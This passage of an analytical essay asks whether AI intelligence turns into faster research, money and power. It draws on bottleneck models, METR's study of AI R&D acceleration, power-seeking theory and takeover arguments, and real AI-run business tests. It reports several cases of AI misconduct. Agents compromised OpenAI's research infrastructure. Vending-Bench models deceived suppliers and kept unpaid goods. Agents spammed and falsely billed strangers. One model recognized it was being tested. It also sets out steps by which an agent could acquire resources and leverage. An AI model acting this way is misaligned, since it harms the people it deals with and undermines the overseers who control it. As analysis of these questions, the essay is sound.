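and each task's share of the budget equals its share of the integral. Wages take about two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, so Jones puts the share of machines at one third. If machines became infinitely productive, their tasks would cost nothing and the integral would fall by a third. Progress would then be $(3/2)^2=2.25$ times as fast.

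The square combines two gains. Free machine work would make progress 1.5 times as fast with the same researchers. The laboratory would also save a third of its budget, which could pay for 50% more researchers and speed up progress by another factor of 1.5. The second gain might take years, because new researchers need training. Jones also treats wages as fixed, but they would probably rise if every laboratory tried to hire at once.

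The same formula gives the ceiling for other cases:

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Share of the old budget spent on the remaining tasks | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| These and 25 percent of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| These and 50 percent of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
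| These and 90 percent of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The first row may be the most realistic for AI that takes over no human tasks, because much of the non-wage budget pays for microscopes, buildings and materials. Most of the gain also comes well before machines are infinitely productive. Making machines 100 times as productive at all their current tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 2.04, close to the ceiling of 2.25.

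The speed of research depends far more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how well it does them. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however good it is. Machines must become roughly 100 times as productive as they are now if AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80 percent.

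For automation to speed up research, machines must still produce more per dollar than people. Suppose they do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, which means they produce four times as much per dollar as people. Using the same machines for every task would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If they produced only as much per dollar as people, full automation would not speed up progress.

In Jones's model, Amodei's tenfold increase requires that the tasks AI can't take over account for less than $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32 percent, of current spending. Amodei assumes something like this, since he imagines a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a biologist does and directs robots or people to carry out the experiments. Jones doubts that AI will take over that much of the work in a field like drug development, but he thinks it could in pure mathematics or software design.

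These figures describe only the initial gain. If each advance makes the next one harder, the gain shrinks over time. For example, if the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the level already reached, research that runs four times as fast eventually gets only about twice as far.

Bottlenecks can also appear between fields. A person whose heart disease is cured may still die of cancer. If one field advances 225 times as fast and another only 1.44 times, the harmonic mean of the two speedups is 2.9. But even small increases compound over time. Raising economic growth by a factor of 1.44, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, would make people about 47 times richer after 150 years, instead of 15 times.

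### Where the bottleneck parameter comes from

All these ceilings depend heavily on $\theta$. If the tasks that AI leaves to others took up a share $q$ of the old budget, the ceiling is $q^{-(1-1/\theta)}$.

| $\theta$ | All current machine tasks | These and 25 percent of human tasks | These and 90 percent of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −1/2 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
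| −1/10 | 86 | 2,048 | 9 trillion |

Jones takes $\theta = -1$ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each scientist or inventor a score for how often others cited their work, then looked for the kind of average that best predicted a team's success from its members' scores. The estimate of $\theta$ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field. A pair with scores of 10 and 2, whose ordinary average is 6, would therefore do about as well as a pair who both scored 3.3.

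There are two reasons this might not carry over to AI. The scientists were not assigned to teams at random, so a weaker partner may be a sign of a minor project rather than the cause of its low impact. For example, a leading scientist may give a minor idea to a student and save the best ideas for work with other leading scientists. Differences between colleagues are also tiny compared with the thousandfold improvements in Jones's examples, and $\theta$ may not stay the same over such a range.

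The error could also go the other way. A strong scientist can correct a weak colleague's analysis but can't make up for a missing telescope, so the bottleneck between thinking and equipment may be tighter than the one between colleagues.

Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced anything like that much faster. Similarly, the AI system AlphaFold made it far easier to predict the shapes of proteins, but this alone has not greatly sped up drug design.

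Such examples show that improving one task has limited effects, but they are weak evidence about $\theta$. Suppose a task makes up 1 percent of research and becomes a trillion times as productive. Even under the geometric mean, which has no ceiling, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast ($10^{12\times 0.01}$).

A better test would vary how well AI does each task in a project and measure the effect on the result. Jones suggests building AI benchmarks for this purpose. PaperBench, an existing benchmark, divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade separately.

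### When physical capital grows slowly

In Kording and Marinescu's model, returns to intelligence level off because physical production can't keep up. They class a task as physical if somebody has to be there to do it, however much thought it takes, so surgery and classroom teaching are physical. In a laboratory, designing an experiment would count as intelligence and carrying it out as physical production.

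In one of their simulations, the stock of AI capital doubles every six months. A simpler version shows how the leveling off works. Let output be the harmonic mean of intelligence and physical production, with intelligence doubling every six months and physical production growing by 3 percent a year:

| Year | Intelligence | Physical production | Output | Growth of output that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
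| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.64 | 64 percent |
| 2 | 16 | 1.06 | 1.99 | 21 percent |
| 3 | 64 | 1.09 | 2.15 | 8 percent |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.16 | 2.32 | 3 percent |

Output grows so fast in the first year that it looks like the start of an explosion, but by the fifth year it is growing barely faster than physical production. A period of rapid growth therefore doesn't show that it will last.

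Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that each additional researcher contributes less to science than earlier ones did. This pattern fits their model, but it would also appear if scientists made the easier discoveries first.

They accept that intelligence would be much more useful if technology turned physical tasks into virtual ones. Amodei expects this to happen when simulations and better experiments on cells replace some work on animals and people. So the disagreement is partly about how soon computers can replace laboratory work.

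### Does computing power limit AI research?

Most experiments in AI research already run on computers, and training and testing models takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power "another gating factor for progress" and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Those who expect a tight limit point out that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to run expensive tests. Suppose experiments take up 60 percent of an AI company's research budget and people the rest. By Jones's formula with $\theta=-1$, replacing all the people with free and infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by a factor of at most 2.8, or 1.7 if the company couldn't buy more chips.

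The opposing argument is that better researchers need less computing power. They can choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small models, and invent ways to train large ones with less computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with data from four AI companies. They found that computing power and researchers were substitutes in one version of their analysis, but complements in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. The data were too limited to show which version is right.

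METR, an organization that tests AI models and studies their risks, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

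This is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show that computing power sets no ceiling. Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period, so the study couldn't show what would happen if it stopped growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks.

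OpenAI's researchers seem to have wanted more computing power than they had. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power going to those models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent. Researchers gave other models 17 percent more than before, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. If computing power had been plentiful, more of it would probably have sat idle. But these figures don't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

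OpenAI's research has also been limited by how much the company can trust its models, a problem that neither intelligence nor more chips would remove. In July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

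EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its AI agents complete research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

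These percentages cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so they are not Jones's share of tasks. The Rundown AI notes that this work changed between March and October. Part of the increase may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate.

A success rate of 46 percent also saves less than 46 percent of a researcher's time. Suppose a project has three tasks that would each take a researcher three hours. An agent tries each task first, and the researcher spends half an hour checking its work. If the agent has failed, the researcher does the whole task.

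| Task | Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79 percent | 1.13 hours |
| A typical task | 46 percent | 2.12 hours |
| Writing code that serves models | 25 percent | 2.75 hours |
| Whole project | – | 6 hours instead of 9 |

The researcher works 1.5 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would save only another 0.63 hours, while perfect serving code would save 2.25. Serving code now takes up 46 percent of the researcher's time, up from a third. In its September report, OpenAI expects that in its own research, too, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

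Measuring output by the amount of code can hide this effect. Commenting on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa about the speed-up at Anthropic, one reader considers researchers who spend half their time coding. If every useful piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, infinitely fast coding can at most double the amount of useful code. A larger increase in code would mean that researchers can partly replace the other work with code, or that some of the extra code isn't worth much.

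The remaining human work includes choosing what to study. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November figures still criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that the agents already replace a good deal of human work.

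The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In Jones's example, AI that takes over 25 percent of human tasks can speed up progress by a factor of at most 4. METR's figure of 1.9 is well below that limit, as expected, because the limit assumes infinitely good AI. The comparison is rough because Claude works under human supervision and supplied some of the ratings behind the 26 percent, and because AI companies divide their budgets differently from the laboratories in Jones's example.

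### New drugs still need patients

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, thanks to years of research on related viruses. US regulators authorized it in December. Instant design would have saved at most two days out of 11 months. Amodei thinks approval should have taken only about two months, but most of the time saved would have come from faster testing and decisions.

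The first results for drugs discovered with AI show a similar contrast. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, compared with about half in the industry as a whole. But only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate.

This is what we would expect if AI is better at designing molecules than at predicting which ones will cure a disease. A molecule can do what its designers intended and still fail because they misunderstood the disease. The table starts from the industry's average success rates between 2011 and 2020, which were 52 percent in Phase I, 29 percent in Phase II, 58 percent in Phase III and 91 percent at the final review.

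| Change | Share of drugs entering trials that win approval |
|---|---|
| None | 8 percent |
| Phase I success rises to 21 in 24 | 13 percent |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 15 percent |
| Every drug passes Phase II | 27 percent |

Predicting Phase II results would help most, but researchers may lack the data about human disease needed to do it. The evidence on AI-discovered drugs is also limited. A few more failures would lower their success rates a lot, and companies may have chosen targets that biologists already understood well.

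One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The company had a candidate drug about 18 months after choosing the protein, but needed more than three further years to get results from a 12-week trial. Among the trial's 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. The result is promising, but the groups were small and a larger trial could still fail.

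In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug they get approved, not counting the cost of tying up money for years. About $430 million of that goes to work before trials, $340 million to the approved drug's own trials, and $630 million to trials of drugs that fail. If AI made the work before trials free, the same money would yield 1.4 times as many drugs. If it also avoided every failure, the same money would yield 4.1 times as many. To reach Amodei's tenfold increase, the trials of successful drugs would also have to cost about 60 percent less.

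Better drugs could provide some of that saving. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. In a standard trial with two groups, the number of patients in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the drug's benefit in standard deviations. This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. A drug with a benefit of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one with a benefit of 0.8 needs only 25.

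But small trials miss rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works.

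## Can an agent that starts with only intelligence acquire the rest?

A drug company with a promising molecule still has to wait for patients, but it already has money, staff and a license. An agent that had nothing except intelligence would need to get all of these from other people. Some writers on AI argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent could do so, in five steps:

1. Resources help with almost any goal, so the agent has a reason to want them.
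2. The agent can earn money by selling its work.
3. Money buys information and equipment.
4. Persuasion wins authority and trust.
5. Each gain makes the next one easier, so a large enough advantage keeps growing.

People who started with little besides intelligence have sometimes begun to acquire the rest. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, mailed pages of theorems to the mathematician G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, and by the next year he was working in Cambridge himself. Two other mathematicians there had already turned him away. Intelligence is easiest to exchange for resources when somebody can check the work, though it may still take several attempts.

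### Why resources help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot. More computing power would help it win, so it would have a reason to seek more even if nobody designed it to.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

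$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a randomly chosen goal, which gives each state a reward, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the total reward of an agent that pursues that goal perfectly from state $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in that total by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

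Suppose one door leads to a room with one outcome and another to a room with three. The agent picks an outcome and keeps it forever, and each goal gives every outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent's power is 1/2 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. The best outcome is in the second room for three quarters of goals. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments with enough symmetry.

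In this example, the agent loses nothing by going through either door, whereas gaining resources usually takes effort and may provoke resistance. If going through the second door reduced the agent's reward by 0.3, that door would be the better choice for only 45 percent of goals. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, makes a similar objection in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*. She argues that taking over the world would be a very impractical way to achieve many goals. More options also matter less to an agent that already has many, since going from three outcomes to nine raises its power only from 0.75 to 0.9. The first step of the argument is therefore sound as a claim about what is useful, but how far an agent would go to get resources depends on the effort and resistance involved.

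### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Stone Age genius

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" an AI could have: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI that was far better than everyone else at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to develop the other five. Bostrom thinks such an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning nobody could stop it from doing as it pleased.

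*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: being able to do nearly everything a human mind can do, having a lot of a single measurable quantity, or being good at prediction and planning. An agent with the first kind would have all six superpowers by definition, but there may be no single quantity for it to increase. An agent that was good only at planning might be a poor speaker. One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once without needing a single quantity. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle whether the abilities that make money would improve along with the rest.

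Yudkowsky argues from human history that resources come from intelligence in the long run, since our ancestors had no money, weapons or laboratories until they invented them. He is again comparing the intelligence of humans with that of chimpanzees. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he expects an AI to find quick ways of turning thought into physical machinery. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would have a strong reason not to wait for slow human factories.

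Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob's advantages come from knowledge and tools that other people built up over thousands of years, and from banks and communications that let strangers cooperate.

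Her example shows that intelligence achieves little without this inheritance. The inheritance is also of little use without a human mind, since a chimpanzee born in Bob's house could not use a bank. An AI would not be in Alice's position, because it learns from the written record of what people have discovered. Its copies could also share new discoveries with one another immediately. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

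These are the best replies to Grace, but they assume that the agent controls the computers. An agent that started with only intelligence would have to pay for every copy.

### From a hundred dollars to a million

If an agent's money grows by a fraction $r$ each month, the time it takes to multiply that money by $M$ is

$$\text{months}=\frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

Turning $100 into $1 million means multiplying it by 10,000:

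| Monthly return | Months from $100 to $1 million | Lead over an identical rival that started a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 926 | 1.1 times as much money |
| 5 percent | 189 | 1.8 times |
| 10 percent | 97 | 3.1 times |
| 20 percent | 51 | 8.9 times |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting sum. An agent earning 5 percent a month would reach its target 47 months sooner if it started with $1,000 instead of $100, but 138 months sooner if it raised its return to 20 percent. The last column shows why Bostrom cares so much about speed. A year's lead makes an agent only slightly richer than its rivals when growth is slow, but may make it rich enough to shut them out when growth is fast.

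High rates of return fall as the sum invested grows. An agent with $100 can profit from opportunities too small to interest anyone else, but these can't absorb $1 million. Suppose the agent earns 20 percent a month on its first $10,000 and 1 percent a month on the rest. It reaches $10,000 in about two years, but then needs another 15 years to reach $1 million. Growing from $100 to $1 million therefore takes longer than it would at a steady 5 percent a month.

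Thinking also costs money. If the agent earns 20 percent a month but pays $50 a month for computing, its wealth next month is

$$W_{t+1}=1.2\,W_t-50.$$

The threshold is $250. An agent that starts with $300 has $1 million after about 54 months, while an equally skilled agent that starts with $200 is broke in the ninth month. Balboni and colleagues found the same kind of trap among poor households in Bangladesh.

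An agent could avoid the trap by selling its labor instead of investing. Say running one copy for a month costs $1,000 and customers pay $1,200 for its work. The profits pay for more copies, so their number grows by 20 percent a month. But if anybody can rent the same model, competitors will offer the same work for less, until the price falls close to $1,000 and the growth stops. An agent can keep earning high returns this way only if it does something its competitors can't.

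### Cars that drive no faster

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that human power comes from tools and the economy as a whole. He notes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would drive just as fast and our power plants would produce the same energy. He says that most machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even perfect designs would make them only 2.5 to 7 times as efficient.

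Building more machines takes energy and other machines. Vinding therefore expects that even if a million times as many agents worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which used its fastest chips to design faster ones for decades, yet its growth slowed.

Intel is a weaker precedent than it seems, because its chips sped up only part of the design work and hundreds of engineers still did the rest. As in Jones's model of research, the unautomated tasks limited the overall pace. AI that did the engineers' work as well would remove that bottleneck, though the shortages of hardware and energy that Vinding describes could become the new one.

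Vinding's argument is also about how fast the whole economy can grow, but an agent can become rich even in an economy that isn't growing by taking a larger share of it. It can buy steel instead of inventing a steel industry. Anyone with enough money can therefore use the economy that Vinding sees as the true source of power. His point becomes stronger as the agent gets bigger. At 20 percent growth a month, $1 million would become $100 trillion, nearly a year's world output, in about eight and a half years. Long before then, the agent would be trying to buy more than other people could make or were willing to sell.

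### Planning far ahead

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI won't take over the world through superior long-term strategy. They expect AI to become far better than people at short-term tasks. But small errors in long-range plans build up, as in any chaotic system, so extra skill helps less the further ahead an agent plans. People can also use AI for short-term tasks, so an AI pursuing its own goals would face people with equally good tools. Its only advantage would be in long-range strategy, where extra intelligence helps least.

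Barak and Edelman are right that skill matters less over long periods if the difficulty is predicting a distant event from the present. But skill can matter more over long periods when a project requires many steps. If a project has 20 steps and better judgment raises the chance of completing each one from 80 to 90 percent, the chance of completing all 20 rises about tenfold, from 1.2 to 12 percent.

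Compounding doesn't need much foresight. An agent that makes 20 percent a month for 51 months never has to plan more than a month ahead. It needs a series of short plans that work and continued opportunities for such returns. The second half of Barak and Edelman's argument, that few of these opportunities will last if everyone has similar AI tools, is therefore more important than the first.

### An AI shopkeeper

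Researchers have begun to let AI run businesses to test whether it can make money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, a version of the Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at well below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added tools, including an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Weekly losses became rare.

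Anthropic suspects that the first version was intelligent enough but lacked the right tools. The experiment can't confirm this, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed together, and the employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. A laser etching machine bought by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, clearly made it much easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit. But people had to notice the need for the machine and pay for it.

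A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so although coordination was easy, it did not supply the judgment that Claudius lacked.

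### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with late deliveries. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515. The best models kept working steadily all year and found goods at low prices.

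That result equals a return of 33 percent a month, but the money couldn't keep compounding at that rate, because one machine serves a limited number of customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. The record had been rising by $822 a month. At that pace, AI would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though progress in AI has often been faster than a straight line would predict.

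Some of the profits came from conduct that could lead a real supplier to sue or stop delivering. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for.

A simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and had read the paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it finished 12th.

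### Fifteen businesses, no profit

A new business has to find its customers, whereas in a simulated year they are already walking past the machine. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses on November 30, 2026, and chose what to sell. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

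| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 AI-run businesses lost money, and the model that ranked first had sold nothing. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

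Advertising costs support Andon's view. Astra spent about $65 per business on advertisements, which would bring 65 visitors to a website at $1 each. Even if one visitor in a hundred would buy on average, 65 visitors would produce no sales about half the time. To be fairly sure that a product sells at a lower rate, the agent would need about 300 visitors without a sale. An agent can buy information, but testing one idea could cost a business with $1,000 nearly a third of its capital.

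The test also lasted only 77 hours, and few human founders would have made a profit by then. But other tests point to the same difficulty in finding customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working phone app for 24 hours with $350. Its engineering impressed the researchers, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers and earned no new revenue. In the same lab's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and none earned anything. Some sent spam, and the researchers canceled one agent's invoices after it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

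Those seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on everything else. This computing bill is the fixed cost from the example with the $250 threshold. An agent that had to pay for its own computing out of $300 would have run out of money before the three days ended.

Giving an agent more money and time has not been enough either. In 2026 Andon opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna, which had $100,000 to spend. About five months later, a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers there and saw that the balance had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told another reporter that he more or less ran the shop himself, while the AI kept a checklist.

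Managers of physical businesses also need facts that nobody has written down. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) describes how another of Andon's AI managers ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff knew from working there that the eggs would probably explode. An agent can pay people for such knowledge, but it has to know what to ask and be willing to listen.

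These models come from the same generation of AI that has proved famous theorems. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author, but a customer has to find a website and trust it enough to pay. So far, turning intelligence into money has been much harder where success depends on strangers' attention and trust.

### Nine minutes of conversation

Persuasion might solve this problem, and the evidence for AI is stronger here. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published two very large studies in 2025. In the first, about 26,000 Americans read short political messages, most of them written by 24 language models of different sizes and kinds. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank sharply as size increased, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

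In the second, nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared participants with people who had not heard the arguments.

Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points, and tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training the model specifically to persuade mattered more, increasing the effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to give the person many facts and pieces of evidence.

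The number of checkable claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the models and instructions, and 75 percent among models that had only their developers' training. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction to use more facts did make the models more persuasive. The claims may not account for the whole effect, because that instruction can change a conversation in other ways.

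A model with everything tuned for persuasion made about 22 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 16 points, or by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An agent that needed to persuade someone only once might accept this, but one that needed lasting trust would eventually lose it because of its errors.

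These models persuaded people mainly by making many claims, rather than through deep insight into the person they were talking to. That limits what greater intelligence could add, since a listener can take in only so many claims in nine minutes. But the experiments can't rule out that a far more intelligent agent might find methods of persuasion that none of these models used.

The effects also fade. When the researchers followed up on some of the conversations a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original change remained. If the same share of the 16 points lasted, about 6 would be left.

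A paid participant loses nothing by agreeing with a political statement, but people can lose a great deal by lending money or obeying an order. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the authority that Patel considers the main source of power. In real politics, opponents would also be trying to persuade people, perhaps with the same models. And in Project Vend, humans did most of the persuading. Employees convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague called Mihir had won an election to become the shop's chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

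### Other people's bank accounts

In all the business tests, people supplied the money, accounts and computing that an agent with only intelligence would lack. Claudius could not buy anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people stocked the shelves. When Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, an employee had to tell it that it had no authority to hire and that the wage was illegally low.

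The staff of the San Francisco shop legally work for Andon Labs, not Luna, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna recommended firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

A failure under these conditions is informative, because an agent that can't make a profit with a bank account would hardly do better without one. The short deadlines and the rules against contacting strangers weaken this inference a little. A success would be harder to apply to an agent that starts with nothing. Suppose half of such agents could make a profit once they had an account, but only one in ten could get an account. Then one in 20 would make a profit, and a test that handed out accounts would overstate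 their chances tenfold.

The tests also measure the models of 2025 and 2026, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about far more capable minds. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents running the company's first seven vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. A few months later, Claudius was avoiding losses in most weeks. This is quick progress, but the human help continued, so it shows agents getting better at using resources people give them, not at obtaining resources from nothing.

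An agent may never need to start with only intelligence, because people who hope to profit from it have a reason to supply what it lacks. In September 2026 Andon began offering outsiders the platform behind its businesses, which gives an agent email, a phone, banking and a browser. With these, an agent can take the argument's early steps much more easily, but the owner keeps the account and can close it.

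How much such an agent could demand depends on how easily the owner could replace it. Suppose a business makes 100 with the agent and 90 with a rival model. Nash's bargaining formula would give the agent 5 and the owner 95. If the business made nothing without the agent, the agent could claim 50, provided it could refuse to work and had a legal right to keep what it earned.
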